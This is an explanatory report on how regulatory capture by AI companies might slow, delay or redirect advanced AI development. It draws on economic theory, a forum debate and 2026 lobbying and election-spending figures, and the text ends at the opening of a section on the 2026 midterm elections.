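# Whether regulatory capture can slow or redirect the development of advanced AI

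## What is regulatory capture, and what would count as slowing or redirecting AI?

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to favor the interests of the industry they govern. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain why agencies meant to restrain railroads, airlines or banks sometimes seemed to protect them instead. The term is now common in arguments over AI, where a few companies build the most capable systems and also advise governments on regulating them.

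One of those arguments is that capture would not halt progress toward very powerful AI, because the companies with influence want to keep building and have little reason to ask for rules that stop them. If rules did stop them, rivals elsewhere would carry on. People often confuse whether capture changes how fast AI advances with whether it changes who builds AI and where people use it. Capture might change who builds AI and where people use it without changing the pace, so evidence about one question may not be evidence about the other.

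### Two definitions of capture

Most discussions of regulatory capture start from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated the state's power to coerce as a resource that firms try to obtain, and he listed four things they want from it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that affect substitutes and complements (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. He acknowledged that some regulation hurts the industry it covers, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought such cases exceptional.

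By Stigler's figures, American oil import quotas cost the country $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Their official justification was national defence. Stigler argued that refiners sought quotas instead of cash because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business, whereas a quota could keep the gain among existing firms. He generalised from cases like this to the hypothesis that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

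Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. The phrase and the article are now closely associated anyway. Stigler's method has been as influential as his thesis. In a later note, he held that analysts should infer a policy's purpose from its effects, by finding out who gained and who lost.

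Later scholars thought this too easy. Almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore built public harm and industry intent into the definition. On their account, capture occurs when regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should be able to do three things:

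- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard may miss some real cases. They think false alarms are the commoner error at present.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply a similar definition to AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They cite Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 literature review for the point most scholars agree on, that capture requires industry influence on policy, and they add that the outcome must go against the public interest. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades a legislature to pass a good law, or when a legislature passes a bad law that no company asked for.

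The two definitions can lead to very different judgments of the same rule, as with American drug testing. The Food and Drug Administration requires companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that this proof is expensive and that large, established firms can bear the expense far better than small innovators, even if the rule does good on balance. Under Stigler's method, the rule looks suspicious because the big drugmakers come out ahead of their small rivals, so perhaps that was its purpose. He might still have counted it among his exceptions if the industry as a whole lost by it. Under the public-interest definition, the rule is not capture so long as the gain to patients outweighs the cost and delay. It would become capture if the big firms had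 successfully pushed the requirements past the point where patients benefit.

Requiring evidence of intent also changes which cases count as capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers commonly blamed incumbent stations for wanting to keep competitors off the air. According to Moss and Carpenter in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of the same book, the historical record contains essentially no evidence for this explanation. Listeners and radio manufacturers supported the decision too, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

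The public-interest definition is the better one for AI, so regulatory capture here means industry influence that turns regulation to the industry's benefit at the public's expense. This definition is awkward to apply because people disagree about whether fast progress in AI is good for the public, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for regulating it. Someone who wants AI soon may see capture in a strict rule, and someone who fears it may see capture in a lax one. Calling a rule capture therefore requires a judgement about what the public ought to have. Claims about the speed of AI development need not involve that judgement, which is a good reason to establish capture and its effect on speed separately.

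### The AI terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do today. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems typically did one job. An *incumbent* is a firm already established in a market, and in AI policy the word usually refers to a leading frontier developer.

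Training a model means adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, its parameters, until it performs well on the training data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Lawmakers find it a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Raising the threshold reduces the number of models the rule covers.

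An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some companies instead keep the parameters private and offer their models only as a service. The difference matters for regulation because a company can withdraw a service but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. There is no agreed test for it, so predictions of when it will arrive usually use a proxy, such as the ability to do a given kind of work without human help.

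In this report, *pace* means the rate at which the best AI systems become more capable, and *deployment* means the use of a trained model, whether by customers or by the company that built it. A rule that keeps a finished model from customers for three months delays their use of it, but it may not slow the pace at all if the company's researchers spend those months using the model to help build its successor.

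### Restricting entry and weakening rules

*Entry-restricting capture*, the kind Stigler described, produces rules that established firms can bear but new firms cannot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government requires every developer of advanced models to hold a licence, and that compliance costs $50 million a year. A company that spends billions on training can easily afford this, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank would have to stop developing advanced models.

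*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes supervising AI on the model of financial regulation, warns that heavy compliance costs may unintentionally entrench incumbents, because only large laboratories can afford to comply. If the effect is unintended, it fails Carpenter and Moss's third test and is not capture, even though it harms start-ups just as much.

Political influence also does not always favour the biggest firms. Stigler reported that under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. He took this as a general pattern in industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The pattern may not apply to frontier AI, which has few firms.

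*Rule-weakening capture* removes or delays rules that would have bound the industry, or leaves them without effect. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive" capture. They give an example from American banking, where two federal agencies issued rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s that stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks and federal thrifts. Lawyers use the term *preemption* when federal law or policy overrides state law in this way. An AI equivalent might be a compute threshold set so high that no existing model reaches it, or a testing requirement with no agency to enforce it.

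Moss and Carpenter think industry now probably pushes to shrink regulation much more often than to expand it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried more about weak or missing AI rules than about excessive ones. Yet according to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI still use "regulatory capture" in Stigler's sense, to mean incumbents supporting strict rules to block newcomers. So two people can agree that AI companies have too much influence but recommend opposite remedies.

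The two kinds of capture may also affect the pace of AI in opposite ways. Rule-weakening capture removes requirements that would have delayed or limited developers, such as a safety test, a waiting period or a cap on the size of a training run. AI then advances faster than it would have under the intact rule, unless the rule would not have constrained developers anyway. Entry-restricting capture leaves fewer companies trying different methods, and those that remain face less competition. Both effects would tend to slow AI development.

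That is only a tendency, so capture alone does not determine whether development speeds up or slows down. Incumbents could spend their protected profits on more research, and talented people who cannot start their own company may join an incumbent instead. An incumbent might also get both kinds of capture in a single bill, with a costly licence for newcomers and an exemption for itself.

### Halt, delay, lower rate, redirection

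People who say that regulation will "slow AI" may have very different outcomes in mind.

A *halt* stops the best systems from becoming more capable for as long as the rule holds. A *one-off delay* moves every later milestone back by the same amount, and progress then continues at its old rate. A *lower rate* of progress moves later milestones back by more than earlier ones. A *redirection* keeps the same pace but changes who builds AI, what they build or where people use it.

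To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose that AI able to run a month-long engineering project unaided is 24 months away if nothing interferes, and that developers will need four generations of models to reach it, one every six months.

A single three-month delay moves the capability's arrival from 24 months to 27. If progress instead slows by a fifth, the capability arrives after 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 months. If development stops for three months at each of the four generations, the delays add twelve months, for a total of 36.

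The table extends the same assumptions to a harder capability that was originally 48 months and eight generations away.

| What happens | Capability 24 months away | Capability 48 months away |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 24 months | 48 months |
| One three-month delay | 27 months | 51 months |
| Rate of progress falls by a fifth | 30 months | 60 months |
| Three-month wait at every generation, all work stopped | 36 months | 72 months |
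| Redirection only | 24 months | 48 months |
| Lasting halt | never | never |

A one-off delay sets development back three months in both columns, while the loss from a lower rate doubles from one column to the other. A wait that recurs with every generation works like a lower rate, even though each wait looks like a small delay. After a single three-month postponement, an observer therefore cannot yet tell whether it belongs in the second row or the fourth.

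The figure of 36 months holds only if all work stops during each wait. If researchers keep working at half their usual speed, each generation takes seven and a half months instead of nine, and the capability arrives after 30 months. If they keep working at full speed, because the rule delays only the release to customers, the company has the capability internally after 24 months, the same as with no rule. The effect of any mandatory wait therefore depends on what work the rule stops.

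Regulation can redirect AI without slowing progress at the frontier. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a case against early, technology-specific legislation, the law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that premature rules can entrench incumbents and push innovation out of contested fields into less regulated ones, where the work is legally easier but not necessarily more fruitful. In AI, this might mean fewer diagnostic tools for hospitals and more tools for advertisers, while the underlying models improve just as quickly as before. Such a shift could matter a great deal, though Dickinson does not measure its size.

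### Slower than what?

The other arrival dates in the table are late only relative to the date in the first row. In real disputes about AI regulation, people tend to leave out that baseline.

Suppose a capability would arrive in 24 months with no regulation and in 30 months under well-designed regulation that included serious testing. The industry lobbies, the legislature weakens the tests, and the capability arrives in 27 months. Whether capture slowed AI depends on the comparison, because the capability arrived three months later than it would have with no regulation and three months sooner than it would have under the well-designed rules. A critic of regulation and a critic of the industry could each accurately cite the comparison they prefer.

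The same problem arises with money. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken its standards and so pays billions of dollars in compliance costs instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than it would be under the stricter standards, but still billions of dollars worse off than it would be without regulation.

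Carpenter and Moss diagnose capture by comparing a regulation with what the public interest would recommend, but they judge how serious the capture is by comparing the regulation with having none at all. Capture is *weak* if the public is still better off with the compromised rule than with no rule. It is *strong* if it does so much damage that the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one. They express this as a formula in which B is the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the loss due to capture. Capture is weak as long as B − K − C stays above the cutoff at which the regulation stops being worth having, and strong once it falls below. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a cutoff of zero, the rule can lose up to 6 to capture before the public would be better off without it.

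For AI, the comparison should depend on the question. Captured rules should be compared with no rules if the question is whether even bad regulation will delay transformative AI. If the question is how lobbying has changed the pace of development, they should be compared with the rules that would have passed without the lobbying, even if those rules would have been badly designed. A clumsy bill might have delayed the capability to 33 months without benefiting anyone. In that case, the companies that got it softened helped the public, so their lobbying was not capture under the public-interest definition.

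Nobody can observe these alternative worlds. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) argues that anyone who alleges capture, in any field, claims to know what regulation in the public interest would have looked like without it, and that people can defend virtually any policy in the language of the public interest. Coglianese adds that we can observe lobbying but not influence, because influence is the difference between what regulators did and what they would otherwise have done. Successive drafts of a bill probably come closest to showing that difference. A deleted clause can prove that stricter wording was once considered, though the companies that wanted it removed may not have caused its removal.

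## Why might captured regulation fail to halt progress?

The argument that captured regulation would do little to the pace of AI rests on three premises:

1. The companies best able to capture an AI regulator make their money from more capable models.
2. They will therefore seek rules that spare their own development.
3. Rivalry punishes any company that slows down, because its competitors, some of them outside the regulator's reach, will overtake it.

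If all of this is true, captured regulation should leave the pace roughly where it would have been with no regulation.

These premises are a reconstruction, because no well-known text seems to set out the whole argument. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*, says that few authors have warned about capture in AI safety and even fewer have described it in detail. The article is mainly about the harms and injustices that captured rules might cause.

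The individual steps are easier to find. It is often said that AI companies profit from better models. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, which is consistent with companies seeking rules that spare them. In the online discussion of Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo feared a "selective pause" that would exempt the big companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes the point about rivals. It argues for regulating the most capable models but concedes that regulation could backfire if companies moved to places with lighter rules.

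### Failing to halt and failing to slow

The premises are good evidence that captured regulation would not halt AI. They are much weaker evidence that it would not slow AI.

If companies persuade a legislature to weaken a safety test, the weaker test may still delay them. Anyone who concludes that the pace of AI development stays the same has to assume that companies get everything they ask for, or that their concessions cause no delay.

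Some people would be content with a delay. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that slowing AI deserves consideration as a response to extinction risk, and criticizes people worried about that risk for historically dismissing the idea.

In an online debate about creating an "FDA for AI," participants considered the extreme case of an agency that approves everything. One predicted that AI developers would soon take over such an agency and use it to hamper competitors or to get official cover for whatever they wanted to do. Another replied that some stamping process was surely better than none, because it would at least slow things down. The person who had proposed the agency added that regulators usually do harm by impeding production. Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast would see that delay as an advantage.

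The paperwork for rubber-stamp approval probably does take time, but it could easily cause no delay in development. If developers can file their forms while they continue training, they pay some legal fees but lose no time. Approval could even speed them up, since it may reassure customers and give legislators a reason to reject a stricter bill.

The burden would also fall unevenly. A third participant pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had plenty of money for compliance, so the agency would barely slow it down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that works on AI safety, might have to stop work. In that case, regulation would end some safety research while barely slowing the development of the most advanced AI.

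### When companies prefer to slow down together

Rivalry explains why no company wants to slow down alone. It is not a reason to oppose a rule that slows everyone.

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, can each keep their present pace or slow down. The numbers are invented and show how much each company values each outcome.

| | B keeps its pace | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its pace** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
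| **A slows down** | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Company A does better by keeping its pace whatever company B does. If B also keeps its pace, A gets 2 instead of 0, and if B slows, A gets 4 instead of 3. The same is true for B, so both keep their pace and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. A law that made both slow down would give them that, so they should lobby for it. If slowing together were worth only 1 to each of them, they would lobby against the same law. Each would still gain by keeping its pace, so we cannot predict from rivalry alone which way the companies will lobby.

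A company might value a shared slowdown because its leaders fear a catastrophe, as some who have called for a slowdown say they do. It would also save money on training the next model while it kept selling the current one. The participant who predicted the capture of an AI agency thought the FDA was remarkably good at impeding progress because this protects the profits of established drug companies. Their existing drugs keep selling while newer ones wait for approval. Similarly, if every new AI model had to wait, companies could keep profiting from their existing models without hurrying to build better ones.

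The second premise leaves out the case where companies obtain a slowdown of this kind at the public's expense. That would be regulatory capture, and it would slow the advance of AI.

### Rivals who are close and unregulated

Rivals can cancel a slowdown only if they are close behind the regulated companies and the rule does not bind them.

Suppose the leading companies would reach some capability in 24 months, and a rule delays them by six. If an unregulated rival is three months behind them, it reaches the capability in month 27, so the rule delays the capability by only three months. If the rival is twelve months behind, it would need until month 36, so the leaders still arrive first, in month 30. In general, if the rule delays the leaders by *D* months and the nearest unregulated rival is *L* months behind, the capability arrives later by the smaller of *D* and *L*. The rule has no effect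 on the pace only if *L* is zero.

This assumes that the rival advances at the same speed whatever the leaders do. A rival that depends on copying the leaders would slow down with them, making the delay longer than the formula gives. A rival that attracted the leaders' staff and investors might speed up and shorten the delay. If foreign developers caught up, legislators might also react by scrapping the rule and urging their own companies to go faster.

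The number of possible rivals matters too. *Frontier AI Regulation* says that frontier models are easier to regulate while only a handful of actors can build them, and that the best approach might change significantly if millions could. With only a handful, one law might cover every developer within a year of the frontier. Even fierce competition among those developers would then not prevent a slowdown, because the law would bind them all.

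### The exchange over *AI Regulation is Unsafe*

An online dispute about badly made AI regulation began in April 2024, when Tabarrok published his essay on his blog and two web forums. He argued that governments are poor stewards of AI risk because officials have little reason to care about harms that fall abroad or after the next election, and good reason to compete militarily and do favours for small, well-organised groups. The forum post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* similarly blames incompetent governments and representatives beholden to special interests.

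Tabarrok's main example was the National Environmental Policy Act, the American law that requires environmental reviews of federal projects. Environmentalists won it at a time of extraordinary political success. By his account, it now exempts oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms, and the cost of complying hurts a clean-fuel start-up such as Terraform Industries far more than it hurts Shell. He expected rules that require permits for AI models to end up favoring established companies too.

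Tabarrok accepted that governments serve special interests, but he granted that government control would probably slow AI progress overall. His complaint was that the most dystopian uses, such as weapons and propaganda, would speed up relative to the rest.

One reason is that the special interests he had in mind were mostly not AI companies. He named copyright holders and drivers' unions, and recalled a 2023 congressional hearing at which one senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that a central AI regulator would be a chokepoint where many kinds of groups could lobby for rules that slow AI development. Licensed professionals, for instance, might want a law requiring a member of their profession to review any AI output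 that competes with their work.

Groups that do not profit from better models have no reason to spare AI development. Strictly speaking, their influence is not regulatory capture, because they are not the industry being regulated. They resemble Stigler's butter producers, who wanted the state to suppress margarine. Still, they may lobby the same agency as the AI companies, and the companies will not always win.

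In the most prominent reply, Kokotajlo objected that advocates of AI regulation already knew it often goes wrong or is captured. They supported it because they thought a world without regulation of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) was "even more doomed". Richard Ngo, another participant, doubted that these advocates had thought hard about capture, because he had seen very little writing on how it might make AI more dangerous. He also disliked the reasoning that a bad policy is worth trying because the alternative is worse. He thought strict regulation might itself cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe.

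Kokotajlo answered that he had raised capture many times in their conversations and had called it the most likely outcome. He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. The comparison works only if the operation has a reasonable chance of helping, and he thought some policies had a better chance than others. He thought the policies then in favour, which combined tests of models with measures to reduce any dangers found, ran a high risk of capture. A general pause appealed to him because it would be harder to corrupt than a more nuanced policy. He did not expect one, however, because "the corporations are too powerful".

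A simple rule probably does give lobbyists fewer clauses to influence. But even a pause has to define what must stop and for how long, and a compute threshold set high enough could exempt every developer that matters. A simple rule is also an easy target for companies that want to defeat it outright. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal was that developers publicly report what their internal systems can do and justify their claims about how those systems will behave. That would not directly slow anyone, though it would make secret projects harder.

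On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Tabarrok also posted the essay, David Mathers argued that the motive behind a rule does not determine its effect on the speed of AI development. Military AI relies on science that companies pay for, so a rule that slows the development of commercial frontier models will slow military AI too, even if it was meant to protect the jobs of cartoon voice actors. The argument applies only to rules that slow frontier development. A ban on synthetic voices in cartoons would close a small market to developers and might not change their training plans.

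Another commenter, tlevin, thought Tabarrok had shown only that governments will regulate AI badly by default. To show that advocating particular rules does harm, tlevin argued, Tabarrok would have to establish that failures like the environmental law were more numerous, or more relevant to AI, than successes like the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol. Tabarrok replied that advocacy has side effects, because people who learn to fear AI may support nonsensical rules. A third commenter, Mjreard, had argued earlier in the thread that other groups would shape regulation anyway, so if safety advocates kept quiet, regulation would go ahead without their ideas.

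The claim that regulation "would not halt progress" overlooks temporary delays, which everyone in the exchange accepted could matter. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would bring about half the benefits of a ten-year pause. Matthew Barnett, who was much more sceptical, argued that for people who care mainly about those now alive, a one-year pause would have to improve the odds of a good outcome by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, since roughly 0.7 percent of the population dies each year.

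### Reverse regulatory capture

A company that wants no regulation can also try to defeat a rule by calling it "regulatory capture". The forum essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* gives this tactic its name. The tactic can work because the people who most distrust big companies are also the most worried about capture. Econlib's *Body Snatchers and Regulatory Capture* observes that libertarians and leftists both think the state favours entrenched interests, though they describe this differently and draw very different conclusions. A warning about capture may therefore persuade people who would ignore a company's complaints about its own costs.

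If the tactic blocks a rule that would have served the public, the outcome is rule-weakening capture. The companies avoid regulation and AI keeps advancing at the same pace, as one would expect from the three premises.

It is unclear how often this happens. When a reader of *Reverse Regulatory Capture* asked for examples, the author gave none, replying that it is sometimes useful to discuss a concept in the abstract. Real cases are also hard to classify. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, warns that efforts to regulate AI risk carry "a big risk of their own", namely capture. Large AI companies that want to stay unregulated may welcome that warning, as may start-ups that fear an expensive licence. But the institute's principles might well have led it to issue the warning even if no AI company stood to gain.

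The essay recommends being as sceptical of companies that oppose regulation as of those that ask for it. It also suggests checking what people said before they had money at stake, and distrusting those who make personal attacks. Earlier statements are useful evidence, though someone who changes jobs may also have good reasons for changing their mind. Manners are a poor guide to trustworthiness, because a competent lobbyist can be polite.

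A better test is how critics respond when legislators fix the problem the critics raised. Suppose a company says that a licence would shut out start-ups, and the legislature then exempts every developer that spends less than $100 million a year on training. A sincere company should drop the objection or explain why the exemption is inadequate. If it promptly raises a new objection and still opposes the whole bill, start-ups were probably not its main concern. Other useful evidence would include private lobbying records, which may contradict a company's public statements, and signs that the critic also objects when the industry weakens rules.

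A company that warns of capture for selfish reasons may still be right that the licence would exclude its smaller competitors. That depends on the cost of compliance and those competitors' budgets, which outsiders can often estimate without knowing anyone's motives.

### Evidence against the premises

1. Against the premise that the companies best able to capture a regulator profit from more capable models, one could show that other groups had the decisive influence over rules on model development. Publishers or licensed professions might, for example, win a restriction that every leading AI company opposed. Another sign would be a leading developer that earned most of its profit from older models and cut its spending on new ones.

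2. The premise that these companies seek rules which spare their own development would be in trouble if they spent money and political effort on a binding limit that covered their own next model, and turned down an exemption from it. Public support for such a limit is weaker evidence, because it costs little while the bill has no chance of passing. It would count for more if the companies kept it up as the vote approached.

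3. If a leading developer slowed down for several months while its competitors did not, and it kept its customers, staff and investors, then rivalry punishes delay less than the third premise requires. It would also count against the premise if every unregulated developer were further behind the frontier than the length of the delay, or if those developers slowed down as well because they had been copying the leaders.

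## How do AI companies influence the rules, and what do they ask for?

The claim that capture would not halt AI depends on AI companies seeking rules that do not restrict their own development. Some of what they do to influence rules is on the public record. American companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they raise, and political groups must report their election spending. Much of the rest happens in private, so researchers rely on interviews and press reports.

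### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy researchers, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

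| Channel | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of technical information | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's expertise and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing official procedures | 1 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

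The counts reflect what these experts noticed and worried about, not how much each channel changed policy. The sample was also small and not random.

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials worry about and which remedies they consider, often before anyone has drafted a rule. According to the interviewees, companies regularly tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or that safety hinders innovation. Companies also publish safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and one think-tank executive thought that these in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer explained that a large company might want the law to copy what it already does, because it would then spend nothing extra while its competitors had to catch up. Such a law could be too weak to protect the public and still be too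 expensive for newcomers.

Once there is a proposal to discuss, lobbyists talk to officials at private meetings, dinners and briefings. Trade associations do the same, and a congressional staffer said that they generally oppose any rules for general-purpose AI. Their position can look like an industry consensus. One interviewee considered this apparent consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

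Officials also depend on companies for technical information. A developer can withhold awkward facts about a model, answer questions slowly, or publicise only its most attractive uses. One interviewee gave the example of GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models, although other developers were still releasing such details.

A company might instead try to overwhelm officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 written responses to 40 federal requests for comment on AI. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that industry can control regulators through the information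 in public comments alone. But their business category covers more than AI developers, and a company that wanted to keep regulators ignorant would also cite very little. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

Research funding influences the rules more slowly. Universities rarely have enough computing power to study the largest models, so their researchers often need a company's help and may choose questions that interest the company. Funding can also work without changing anyone's mind, because a company can give money and advisory posts to academics who already agree with it, and their views will then reach officials more often. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small circle of people at a conference, all critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large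 share had.

Companies also hire people from government. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves matter in the United States. Some thought such moves would matter more once AI rules exist, because companies that have to follow the rules would value the people who wrote them.

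Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They feared weak regulation, which could mean exemptions for particular companies, duties that fall on a model's users instead of its developer, or self-regulation in place of law. One interviewee pointed to attempts to narrow the EU's AI Act by raising its compute threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models.

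In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues compiled a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common patterns were "narrative capture", such as claims that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers breaches and contentious interpretations of existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

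News articles are good evidence that companies use these tactics, but poor evidence of how often. A journalist can easily report a slogan from a summit speech but may never hear about a private meeting, so narrative capture could top the list because it happens in public. An article can also report that an executive called regulation "red tape" without establishing that any official changed a rule as a result. Some of the cases, such as companies breaking copyright law, would not be regulatory capture under the public-interest definition, because breaking a law does not change it in the company's favour.

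### The cost of waiting

Legislators might hope to avoid bad rules by waiting until they understand AI better. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that by then they may no longer be able to act. Steven Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, wrote the chapter for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. It has no equations, but it does rest on definite assumptions:

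- the policymaker wants to serve the public;
- people learn what harm a technology does mostly by using it, so they learn faster as the industry grows;
- the industry gains political power as it grows;
- the industry uses that power to block rules it dislikes.

At first, the policymaker can impose any rule but does not know which one is right. As the industry grows, she learns more but loses power. If she loses too much power before she learns which rule is right, she will not be able to pass it.

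Suppose, with invented figures, that the harms of an AI product become clear once 100 million people use it, but its makers can block any bill once they have 60 million users. On these assumptions, a policymaker would be no better off if growth from 60 million to 100 million users took six years instead of two, because her knowledge and the industry's power both depend on the industry's size. It would help if researchers could find the harms in a laboratory before many people used the product, but Callander thinks such learning is limited in practice.

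Callander proposes weakening the link between size and power. A legislature could give an independent agency authority over AI early on, although the industry might then capture the agency. The legislature could also keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ many people and have the public's sympathy. In Callander's best case, companies compete in politics as well as in the market, and they reveal useful information as they lobby against each other.

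The assumption that growth brings political power is the easiest to doubt. Callander supports it with the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. But money is only one of the four sources of power he lists, along with the number of votes connected to the industry, where those votes are, and public sympathy. The AI industry is doing badly on the last of these. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. If growth keeps making AI companies richer and less popular, policymakers may have longer to act than the chapter suggests.

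Callander also describes how political power could slow the technology itself. The first companies in a market are usually the first to gain influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods. Later companies then have a reason to copy those methods, so better alternatives may go unexplored. This would be entry-restricting capture that slows progress, though Callander does not estimate by how much.

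### What the lobbying money is for

The table compares lobbying totals from the latest quarterly filings, which cover July to September 2026, with the first-quarter totals that the campaign group Tech Oversight published. The latest totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and Meta's comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

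| Company | January–March 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.53 million |

The totals in the last column were records for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Adding the third quarter to the first-half totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives nine-month totals of about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI.

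The four companies' lobbying totals are not strictly comparable. Nvidia reports its spending under a definition in the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on issues related to its social networks. All four sums are tiny for companies of this size, but they pay for a lot of contact with officials. Together with Alphabet and Microsoft, these companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

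The filings also list the subjects each company lobbied on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, Anthropic's included the AI provisions of a child-safety bill, export controls, and a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for the electricity their centres use. OpenAI's included copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, and protection from antitrust law when companies share information. Nvidia's ranged from export controls to 6G networks. The list does not show which side a company took. OpenAI could have argued for stricter cybersecurity assessments, looser ones, or whichever version its models would already pass. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a spending total does not establish that anyone in government changed a decision.

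Lobbyists and policy experts told the Financial Times, according to PYMNTS, that the industry wants to stop tougher regulation and to shape the rules on data centres, on testing and releasing advanced models, and on publishing model parameters. Release rules became urgent in June 2026, when the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the lobbying aimed as much to deter regulation as to win industrial policy that supports AI companies. Both aims would tend to keep AI development going at least as fast as before.

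### The 2026 midterm elections

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel of influence in only four of the 17 interviews in early 2024. By the midterm elections of November 2026, two political networks backed by AI industry money had spent a combined total of more than $100 million, according to their own and press counts.

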